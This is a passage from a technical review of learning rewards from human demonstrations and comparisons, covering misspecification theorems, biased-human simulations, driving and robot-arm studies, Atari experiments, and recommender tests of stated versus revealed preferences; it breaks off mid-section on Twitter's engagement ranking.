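The left side averages over the demonstrations the person might give, and the right side over the states the person visits. The proof assumes that both the person's choices and the model's respond smoothly to θ, a property called strong log-concavity. The constant c measures its strength. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this property fails, but they report that many common biases satisfy it.

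For a person who discounts the future too steeply, they also limit the divergence itself:

KL divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, γ̃ is the discount factor that the learner assumes, and γ\* is the one the person uses. The limit shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 40. A divergence that large would mean that the model typically gave the person's actions about e⁻⁴⁰ of their true probability, so the guarantee says almost nothing about this case.

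Their other theorem shows how badly reward inference can fail when actions are continuous, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who almost exactly matches the human model in every state, but whose inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person has to depart from the model at precisely the recorded actions. If the recordings contain a steering angle of 12.3 degrees, the driver departs from the model at 12.3 degrees but matches it at 12.2 and 12.4. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely.

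Their simulations support the optimistic theorem. On three small grids, the demonstrator could stop at a nearby reward or take a longer, more dangerous route to a bigger one. 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as they made the learner's human model more like this program.

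Each of these tests had only one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues had 22 unknown weights. With more unknowns, a learner has more ways to fit biased behavior by changing the wrong part of the reward.

### When small errors reverse the policy

A small error in the reward can also cause a large error in the policy. Suppose a purchase is worth 91 to someone today, and the bill costs them 100 next month. Next month's costs should count at 92%, so the purchase is a loss of 1. In the shop, the person counts them at 90%, so the purchase feels like a gain of 1 and they buy 73% of the time. A learner that assumes 92% can explain this only by inferring that the bill costs them 97.8. That is an error of only 2.2%, but a machine trained on this reward always buys, when the best policy is never to buy.

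In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between parameters. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the functions are opposites. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. They add that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds.

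Skalse and Abate prove that, by this measure, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can put the inferred reward function as far as 0.5 from the true one, at which point the two are almost unrelated. This is because, as in the purchase example, some purchase looks worthwhile under one discount factor and not the other, however close the two are. The same result holds if the learner is slightly wrong about the probabilities of what happens next, and it applies to all the standard human models, including the Boltzmann formula. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

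Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small deviations from the model can mislead a learner, but the proof relies on reward functions that make a person nearly indifferent between all options. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses an option 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. A learner whose model is off by half a percentage point can therefore mistake one case for the other. Skalse and Abate accept that such reward functions are probably rare, and suggest excluding them.

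Other errors are harmless, and Skalse and Abate identify exactly which ones. A learner that applies the Boltzmann formula to single actions finds the best policy for the original environment if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. This result extends the restaurant example, where only a strong enough bias changed the policy, to any number of states and actions.

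The guarantee covers only the original environment. For example, the car that learned from a driver who was careless about dinner but careful about roads went wrong only when a new choice involved a trade-off between the two. If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best one, the Boltzmann model tolerates no error except a wrong β, and a learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates none.

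The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they concern different questions. Hong and colleagues bound the average error when a person's choices respond smoothly to θ and only one θ fits best. Skalse and Abate ask whether there is any reward function for which the learner would go badly wrong, and they measure error by its effect on policies. Their measure is more relevant to whether two trained machines would behave differently, but a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the worst case occurs.

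Both sets of theorems are about demonstrations. An IRL algorithm needs the discount factor and the transition probabilities because it has to infer what the person expected from each action. A learner can interpret comparisons of finished recordings without them if the judge only adds up the rewards, but not if the judge evaluates the quality of the decisions, as Knox and colleagues' delivery game suggests people do.

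### People who don't yet know what is best

Two papers from May 2026 study people who make poor choices because they lack knowledge. One, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), considers someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers.

If the learner assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero over time, it can do nearly as well as the viewer by always predicting that the latest choice is the best one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds the viewer's by at most 1. But no algorithm can be sure of recovering the rest of the reward function, because someone who watches only thrillers, like the driver who never errs, reveals only which option is best.

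The learner can recover the whole reward function if the viewer makes Boltzmann errors and their own estimates of the rewards approach the truth. It only has to count how often the viewer chooses each option:

R(a) = (1/β) log(share of choices that were a) + constant

Early mistakes matter less as the viewer makes more choices. If the viewer learns quickly enough, the learner's total error after T choices grows roughly as √T, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The proof covers only errors that disappear with experience, so it doesn't apply to a driver who stays impatient.

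Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several demonstrators who each know only part of the task. Their simulated demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid containing 20 shortcut portals. Each knew about one portal and walked past the other 19. Because almost every demonstrator ignores any given portal, a learner using the maximum entropy method tends to infer that the portals aren't worth using.

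Adding demonstrators hardly helped the maximum entropy method. Kim and colleagues scored each learned reward function by how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under that function, so a perfect score would be 0. The maximum entropy method scored 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with all 20. Their own method sets a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy and keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit. Its score improved from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20.

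A similar problem arose in training a reward model based on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to recognise the correct use of five arithmetic tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one of the tools. After maximum entropy training, the model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The new method raised this to 70%.

Switching to the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Kim and colleagues prove that the maximum entropy method and a Bradley–Terry method can each have an error above some fixed size, even on data where the error of the method they propose is arbitrarily small. But the Bradley–Terry method in this proof ranks demonstrators by quality, whereas a human judge compares individual clips. Their proposed method also requires a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, which engineers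 usually don't know and would have to guess and adjust.

### When a bias reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that a learner with an exact model of a person's bias can infer the reward function better from that person than from a perfectly rational one. They simulated people who planned only a few steps ahead, overestimated the chance of good outcomes, or had other biases, and tested the learner in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions in each. Every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses improved inference at some strength.

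Another simulation has a driver who wants to join a lane with two slower cars in it while keeping to a target speed. The four possible reward functions differ only in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the reward function from watching them. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they leave the road to overtake the car in front. The learner can use this bad decision to infer how much they care about speed.

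| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log loss is lower when the learner gives the true reward function a higher probability. Guessing among the four reward functions gives 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. Narrowing the four down to two would give a loss of 0.69. The other columns come from a second learner, which estimates a single set of weights. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. A reward of 1 is the best possible, and driving straight at a constant speed earns 0. The researchers started this learner's search at the true weights, so it would probably do worse in practice.

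In the last row, as in the cases Metz and colleagues found, a poorly inferred reward function still produced a fairly good policy.

The benefit disappears when the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a Boltzmann model in place of the correct one, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. In one small grid, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they don't notice a bigger one further away. The Boltzmann model assumes the person considered both rewards, so the learner infers that the nearby one can't be much smaller.

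An approximate model of the person's bias often avoided most of this damage. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. A learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better than the Boltzmann learner, for example when it assumed gradual discounting for a person who ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps. A nearly correct discount factor was often good enough in these simulations, although Skalse and Abate's theorems show that this can't be guaranteed.

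### Biased demonstrations and biased comparisons

The closest simulated comparison of the two channels is in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). The simulated people moved around a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner. The reward function gave each colour a value, and the learner considered 1,000 possible sets of values.

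The learner received demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. In an emergency stop, the person watched the robot's planned trajectory and chose when to halt it, with the probability

P(stop at step t) = exp(β r(t)) / Σₖ exp(β r(k))

Here r(t) is the total reward up to step t, and the sum runs over every step at which the person could have stopped the robot.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases. A myopic person used too low a discount factor. A person with extremal bias cared about the most intense moment of an experience and neglected the rest. An optimistic person gave good outcomes too much probability:

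P̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) exp(τ (r + γV(s′)))

V(s′) is the value the person expects from the next state onwards, and τ sets the strength of the bias. Suppose a road is equally likely to be clear, worth 2, or jammed, worth 0. With τ = 1, the person acts as if the probability of a clear road were 88%. A negative τ makes the person pessimistic. In all three cases, the person also made Boltzmann errors, with β = 1.

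The team compared three learners. The default learner modeled the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the exact learner was given the person's bias. The fitted learner also used the Boltzmann model, but first estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. Every learner then received five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward function. They scored the resulting policies by regret, where 0 matches the best policy and 1 matches random movement.

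When the learner used demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret if the person was myopic or had extremal bias, though often not to the level of the exact learner. For someone with both biases at medium strength, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for the exact one, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting β made little difference for optimism, and regret rose as the person became more optimistic or pessimistic.

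A single number, β, can partly compensate for a systematic bias because a low value keeps the learner from treating mistakes as strong evidence against the true reward function. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options, and its reward is lower by 2. With β = 1, the learner assigns this choice a probability of 12% under the true reward function. With β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake nearly rules out the true reward function. Assuming too low a β is safer than assuming too high a β, because if the person never errs, the true reward function remains one of the best explanations whatever β the learner uses.

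Optimism was harder to correct because the best β varied more from one reward function to another. For extreme optimism and pessimism, no reward function explained the behaviour well. For extreme myopia, with a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann formula fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward function the team sampled. A good fit to someone's behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner has found out what they want.

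The team simulated biased comparisons only for myopia. The judge discounted the later steps of each trajectory, so the same bias affected both channels. Fitting β again helped a lot, but even the exact learner could recover the reward well only over a narrower range of discount factors. The likely reason is that a judge with a discount factor of 0.5 gives the tenth step only 0.2% of the weight of the first, so the judge's answer gives very little information about most of the trajectory. A myopic demonstrator makes a new choice at every step, each of which gives some information about the nearby tiles. One bias can therefore affect the two methods differently even when equally strong in both channels.

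Optimism should affect demonstrations but not comparisons, because a demonstrator has to predict what will happen, while a judge who adds up the rewards in a finished trajectory does not. Ghosal and colleagues point this out but didn't simulate it. With enough comparisons from an optimistic person, a learner should find a good policy in cases where the same person's demonstrations lead to a bad one.

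They also didn't measure the distance between the policies learned from one biased person's demonstrations and comparisons. They measured only how much reward each policy lost, and two policies that lose the same amount could still behave quite differently. Not all of the simulated biases match the psychological evidence. People neglect all but the most intense moments mainly when they look back on an experience, but the simulated people with this extremal bias showed it while giving demonstrations.

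### Noise and the controls

Random errors can also make one channel more useful than the other, even when β is the same in both. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback when β was high, but less informative than comparisons when β was low.

Suppose a learner must infer whether a driver loves the coast road (worth 4) or hates it (worth −4). The 98 other routes are all worth 0. With β = 0.5, a driver who loves the coast road takes it only 7% of the time because there are so many alternatives, so most of their demonstrations reveal little. When asked to compare the coast road with one other route, the same driver picks it 88% of the time. With β = 3, they take the coast road on more than 99.9% of drives. A demonstration is then as clear as a comparison, and it could also have revealed a love of any of the other 98 routes.

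Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people on the same kind of grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. To make the demonstrations difficult, the researchers ran the game at six steps per second and had the player's marker keep sliding in its last direction unless the player pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each trajectory had spent on each colour.

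Fitting β to each person's other answers significantly improved the policies learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not those learned from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes anyway. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), for example by requesting more comparisons from someone who is clumsy at the controls.

As in the delivery game, the researchers supplied the reward functions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people have different preferences when acting and judging. Difficult controls can make the two channels differ even when the goal is the same. A study of real drivers would have to separate errors caused by the controls from a bias in what people choose to do.

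## What do studies of drivers and robot teachers show?

People often want a car to drive differently from how they drive. This is good evidence that one person's actions and judgements can favour different policies, though it doesn't show that bias is the reason. No published experiment appears to have trained one policy on a person's demonstrations and another on the same person's comparisons, then measured how differently the two behave. Several studies come close, but each lacks part of that design.

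### Drivers who became passengers

Engineers who used IRL to teach cars a driving style generally assumed that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on 15 students. Each student drove a simulated 9.6-mile route for 15 to 20 minutes, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads. The route contained 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down.

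The same students returned on a later date and rode as passengers through six of the tasks, which the researchers had grouped into four tests. The cars used four driving styles, which were aggressive, defensive, another participant's and the student's own. The researchers did not tell the students that one of the styles was theirs. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving by its jitter, so the team smoothed the steering, changed the scenery and shuffled the tasks. After each test, participants rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would want it for everyday use.

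The team scored how defensive each drive was by averaging features such as the distance to the car ahead, how early the driver braked and the speed in turns. The styles people preferred were significantly more defensive than their own (p = .0121). That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test used about 60 pairs of scores from only 15 people.

Nine of the 15 drivers preferred a style other than their own on at least one test. Someone who picked among the four styles at random would do so 255 times out of 256, so this is not very striking. The other six preferred their own style on every test, so their driving must have contained a lot of information about what they wanted.

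The difference was significant on only two of the four tests. In one, people changed lanes while another car approached quickly, then merged back into steady traffic. In the other, they stopped at a traffic light and turned left. On a third test, where the car ahead slowed down, people on average preferred a less defensive style than their own. Several had left more room than even the defensive car did, and one complained that their own driving left more room than they would have left.

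Like that participant, between 46% and 67% of people misidentified their own driving style on each test. The style they thought was theirs correlated weakly with how they had driven (r = .40) but strongly with the style they preferred (r = .86). Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

People may have one idea of good driving and not notice when they depart from it, which would be a bias in how they act. Or they may assume that any driving they like resembles their own. The participants gave both ratings in the same interview, so the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

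### Bias or a change of seat

Even if the car drives as well as its owner, a person with no bias can want different things as a driver and as a passenger. Suppose the time saved by taking a bend fast is worth 4 to them. When they drive, they are holding the wheel and know what is coming, so the sideways force subtracts only 2. When they ride, they can't brace in time, and the force subtracts 5. The fast bend is therefore worth 2 to them as a driver and −1 as a passenger.

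With β = 1, this person takes the bend fast 88% of the time as a driver, but as a passenger prefers the fast car only 27% of the time. An IRL algorithm that doesn't account for the change of role trains a car that takes the bend fast, while a reward model fitted to the passenger's comparisons trains one that slows down. The second car is better, even though the person's errors were only random in both roles. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control, which fits this explanation.

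The experiment also didn't train any policies or fit a reward function to the students' driving or ratings. The students rated driving styles one at a time instead of comparing pairs of clips. A recording of someone's driving also differs from what IRL would produce, because it repeats the person's occasional mistakes.

Offering only a few driving styles may have exaggerated the gap. A student who wanted to leave slightly more room could do so only by choosing another style. On the two tests with significant differences, the defensive car left far more room than most students had left. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the best of a few options, not the style people really wanted.

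The two methods would probably still have trained cars to drive differently for some of these students, because the ratings favoured more defensive driving than the demonstrations showed. It is unclear how different the cars would have been, or whether a bias caused the difference.

### Later studies of driving

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, also replayed people's driving to them, this time in a simulator with a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 steered along five kilometres of rural road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming lorries, while the computer controlled the speed. The researchers told participants that this drive was for getting to know the route, and secretly recorded their steering.

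The participants then rode with their own steering and with three computer-controlled styles. A passive style took bends gently and moved away from oncoming lorries, a second kept to the middle of the lane, and a sporty one cut corners and cornered harder.

| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Middle of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
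| Own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

People rated their own steering significantly below the passive style on all three measures, and only 18% clearly recognised it as theirs. However, half the group had never driven a simulator before, and the replay repeated any clumsy corrections they had made. The low ratings may partly reflect poor control of an unfamiliar simulator.

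Earlier results also conflict. Haselberger and colleagues cite four studies in which people preferred their own driving style, two in which they didn't, and two in which the preference depended on age.

A car that learns someone's style could avoid some of the flaws of a recording. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) built one by training a neural network on the motorway driving of 30 people. The network summarised a driver's style in three numbers and used them to predict speed, following distance and lane changes. The team then found these numbers for 24 new people, and each rode in a simulated car that copied their style. The simulated cars matched people's speed with 93.6% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81.0%.

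Each person also rode with a more cautious and a more aggressive version of their own driving style. The researchers made these versions by shifting the three numbers in the direction that predicted a lower or higher score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. More than a quarter of the participants preferred the cautious version, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to find the cautious version more competent than the copy, while self-described fast drivers tended to find the aggressive version more competent and trustworthy.

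Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they tested many correlations on only 24 people. But if the pattern is real, engineers would need to know which way each person's judgement differs from their driving, because making every car a little more cautious than its owner wouldn't correct the difference for everyone.

Some of the caution may come from distrust of the machine. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, surveyed 352 people about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive, and scored the answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). The average score was 0.482 for people's own driving and 0.381 for the car. Among people who said they trusted the technology, the two scores did not differ significantly.

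This fits Dandekar and colleagues' finding that people's judgements of a car depend on how skilful they think it is. But the survey compares two kinds of statement, because a survey answer about driving isn't a demonstration. The students in Basu's study showed how poorly people can recognise their own driving style.

Despite these results, some engineers still assume that people want a car to drive the way they do. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that users would expect a car's style to closely resemble their own habits. Its system uses preference learning to place each driver on a single scale of driving style.

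### Training a robot arm twice

The closest thing to a direct test is a robotics study, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019). Fifteen people each trained a robot arm in two ways. The robot had to bring its gripper close to a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table.

In one condition, an IRL algorithm learned from five demonstrations, which the person gave by steering the robot arm with a keyboard. In the other, a method called DemPref learned from one demonstration and 15 questions about which trajectory the person preferred. DemPref is designed partly to reduce the number of questions needed. The demonstration narrows down the plausible reward functions, and the person's answers then refine the estimate.

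Both methods learned how much to weight the distance from the target, the height above the table and the distance from the block. The researchers then used PPO to train a policy on each reward function and ran both policies on the real robot, with the objects in a new arrangement.

Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better than the IRL robot, and they also preferred DemPref as a way to train a robot (p = 0.0201 for both). In many cases, the IRL robot didn't reach for the target. IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding the block, which mattered when the block stood closer to the robot than in training.

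Suppose, for example, that reaching the target earns a reward of 5, and passing the block carries a penalty of 1 in the training arrangement and 3 in the new one. The robot should reach for the target in both. If IRL infers twice the true penalty, reaching still has a net value of 3 in training, so the error doesn't show. In the new arrangement the net value is −1, so the robot stays where it is.

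The amounts of feedback were at least roughly fair, because Palan and colleagues chose them so that both methods came about equally close to a simulated person's true reward function. But real participants, unlike the simulated person, had to steer with a keyboard, and they struggled. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". The researchers also expected IRL to do better with more varied training arrangements and better-chosen features.

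The experiment therefore produced two policies from the same person, but it can't show that the person's biases caused the difference between them. The researchers told everyone what the robot should do, so the study did not measure what people themselves would have wanted it to do. Also, no robot learned from comparisons alone.

Palan and colleagues tested learning from comparisons alone in simulation. Without a demonstration, the learner needed 20 questions on a robot arm task, 30 on a driving task and 35 on Lunar Lander to match the accuracy it reached with one demonstration and 10 questions. More demonstrations didn't always help. On the robot arm, starting with three was worse than starting with one.

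Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, report the same 15-person experiment, so their paper isn't an independent replication. They usefully distinguish two ways demonstrations can mislead. A person may be unable to make the robot do what they want, or may control it well but act on a habit or bias. As examples of the second, the paper cites Basu's drivers and an experiment in which people took too much or too little risk, depending on what they stood to gain or lose.

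Researchers could separate the two by repeating the experiment with easier controls, such as by letting people guide the arm by hand. If the demonstrations still led to a different policy, clumsiness would be a poor explanation. Difficult controls and assigned goals also limit what anyone can conclude from the seven people Ghosal and colleagues tested.

Another version of DemPref asks the person to rank their demonstration against two trajectories that the robot generates. Palan and colleagues tried this version only in simulation, where it helped most when the demonstration was poor. If a real person ranked their demonstration below one of the robot's trajectories, that would be direct evidence that their actions and judgements disagree, though it wouldn't show why.

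### Different policies from the same kind of judgement

Bıyık and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which questions to ask and found that two policies can differ even when both come from one person's comparisons.

Volume removal, the older way to choose questions, looks for one where either answer would make many candidate reward functions less plausible. Its flaw is that a question comparing two identical trajectories gets the best possible score, although the answer teaches the learner nothing. The person picks between them at random, so each answer has a probability of one half under every reward function, and either answer halves the weight of every candidate.

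Bıyık and colleagues instead chose the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is uncertainty in bits, w is the set of reward weights, and E averages over the weights that the learner considers plausible. The first term is how unsure the learner is about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The gain is largest when the learner can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy to give.

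Fifteen people answered 15 questions of each type about a simulated car and 15 more questions of each type about a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets. They then watched one trajectory based on each of the two learned reward functions. In both tasks, they significantly preferred the trajectory based on the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). They also found those questions easier to answer.

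The way the software picks its questions can noticeably change the behaviour it learns, even when the same person answers the same number of questions. An experiment that tests demonstrations against comparisons would have to rule out this effect before attributing a gap between them to human bias.

People's preferences may also depend on how they view the clips. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants judged the same 25 pairs of robot trajectories in virtual reality and in two flat-screen views. Their answers in any two views agreed only about 70% of the time. The researchers also trained a policy for each type of display and compared how the robots moved around obstacles and people.

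Random error could explain much of the disagreement. Someone who picks their preferred trajectory 82% of the time, regardless of the display, would give the same answer both times for 70% of the pairs. A study of actions and judgements should therefore repeat some questions unchanged to measure how often people give different answers.

### An early experiment with Atari games

Researchers have trained separate policies on demonstrations and comparisons, but the two kinds of data did not come from the same person. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the system of Christiano and colleagues to nine games. An expert game tester gave the demonstrations. A program that knew the game's score made most of the comparisons, and human contractors made the rest in separate runs.

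One agent used imitation learning rather than IRL, because it copied the tester's moves without inferring a reward function. A second learned only from comparisons, and a third learned from both moves and comparisons. These last two agents received up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds.

The results varied widely by game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations did better after 1,100 comparisons than an agent without them did after 6,800. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse, because the tester played worse than the agents could learn to play.

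The agent that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons beat the one that only copied demonstrations in every game except Private Eye, although in some games it needed more comparisons to do so.

Most of these differences have little to do with bias. An agent that never reaches the important parts of a game produces no useful clips to compare, but a demonstration can show it how to get there. The tester's skill also limited the agent that copied them, whereas a judge can recognise play better than their own.

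In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors comparing clips penalised the character's death, although the game's score does not. They also tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, which was meant to help but sometimes taught the agent to repeat the same pointless moves. Agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than those trained on the program's comparisons in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider.

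A consistent habit in how people judge can therefore make a policy worse. The contractors gave no demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have played with the same habits.

### Making pizza with a robot

In the more recent *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learned each person's preferences in two separate ways, from what the person did and from what they approved of. Twenty-one people each made three pizzas with a robot that passed them the ingredients. Before starting, each person chose a preference from a list. The options covered the order of the ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and how many could be on the shared worktop at once.

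The robot could learn from the person's own work, because someone who prefers cheese first will tend to add it first. The learner applied the Boltzmann formula to each of the person's actions. The person could also press one button to approve of the robot's behaviour and another to disapprove. The learner treated an approved action as better than its alternatives and a disapproved action as worse.

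Candon and colleagues first used a practice pizza to estimate how reliable each person's actions and button presses were. They then inferred the preference from the actions, the button presses or both, and simulated a robot following the inferred preference.

| Evidence | Error in the inferred weights | Robot actions that differed from the best ones |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Buttons | 1.005 | 46.6% |
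| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The errors did not differ significantly among the three (p = 0.07). In an earlier test with simulated people who made only random mistakes in their actions, the error was almost the same for actions (0.24) as for buttons (0.25). The simulated people responded to everything the robot did, but real people pressed the buttons only when they chose to, so a shortage of button presses could explain why the buttons did worse with real people.

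The figures also don't show how differently the two robots behaved, because Candon and colleagues compared each one only with the best possible robot. If both robots faced the same situations, one that was wrong 33% of the time and one that was wrong 47% of the time could disagree on as few as 13% of their actions, or as many as 80% if they were never wrong in the same situation.

The method also assumes that one set of weights explains both how a person works and how they want the robot to work. That is reasonable when people pick a preference from a list and the researchers check that they understand it, but less so when people bring their own preferences and habits, as Basu's drivers did. Researchers could run the missing test in the same kitchen by letting people cook in their usual way, asking them to compare pairs of recordings instead of pressing buttons, and counting how often the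 two robots choose different actions.

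## What do recommendation experiments show about clicks and stated wishes?

The robot studies had about 20 participants each. Experiments with social media and news recommendations have had hundreds or thousands, which makes them the largest source of evidence on how people's behaviour differs from their statements.

A social media feed follows a policy. The state is the user and the posts available to show them, and the action is choosing the next post. Engineers can fit this policy to what users do, such as clicking, replying or lingering on a post, or to what users say they want to see. The resulting feeds differ, but the evidence is indirect because clicks and survey answers only roughly correspond to demonstrations and comparisons.

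Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the worry about clicks with an imaginary smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and keeps only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, then orders more of them. It predicts the owner's eating correctly, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

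### Two recommendations for the same reader

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for what people actually want to read and another for what they would ideally want to read. They first showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles. For each post, people rated how likely they were to read the article now, how likely they were to save it for later, how much they "actually" wanted to read it, and how much they would "ideally" want to read it.

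The researchers set aside ten articles as possible recommendations. For each one, they trained two random forests, which are models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Both used a person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles. One predicted the person's "actual" rating of that article, and the other predicted the "ideal" rating.

The two recommenders' policies would have chosen different articles for 448 of the 898 people, or about half. That share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary news, because the researchers chose the ten articles according to how much people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed. The models' predictions were also off by about 25 points out of 100 on average, and two imprecise models can choose different articles for someone whose actual and ideal wishes are the same.

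In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 articles and then received a recommendation chosen by one of the two models or at random. The researchers published their predictions and analysis plan in advance. Their main comparison covered the 2,504 people who received a model's recommendation and for whom the two models chose different articles.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
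|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The choice in the first row differed from an ordinary click because participants had to read something, and the alternative to the recommended article was drawn at random from the ten. All participants then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the table includes ratings from people who would have skipped it.

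Each recommender did better on the measures closest to what it had learned to predict. The "ideal" one was more likely to suggest tips on personal finance, while the "actual" one was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. Unsurprisingly, people enjoyed the scandal more but felt that the tips did them more good. The "ideal" recommender did slightly better on two more neutral measures, willingness to pay and willingness to come back.

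However, neither recommender learned from behaviour. The "actual" preferences and the ratings that both models took as input were self-reported too. The experiment therefore shows that one person's answers to two different questions can lead to different policies, but it doesn't show that their actions and judgements do. Someone who says they actually want to read about the scandal has noticed the temptation, but a habit they hadn't noticed could be missing from both sets of answers.

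### Ranking tweets by engagement and by request

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a real feed that had learned from behaviour. In spring 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

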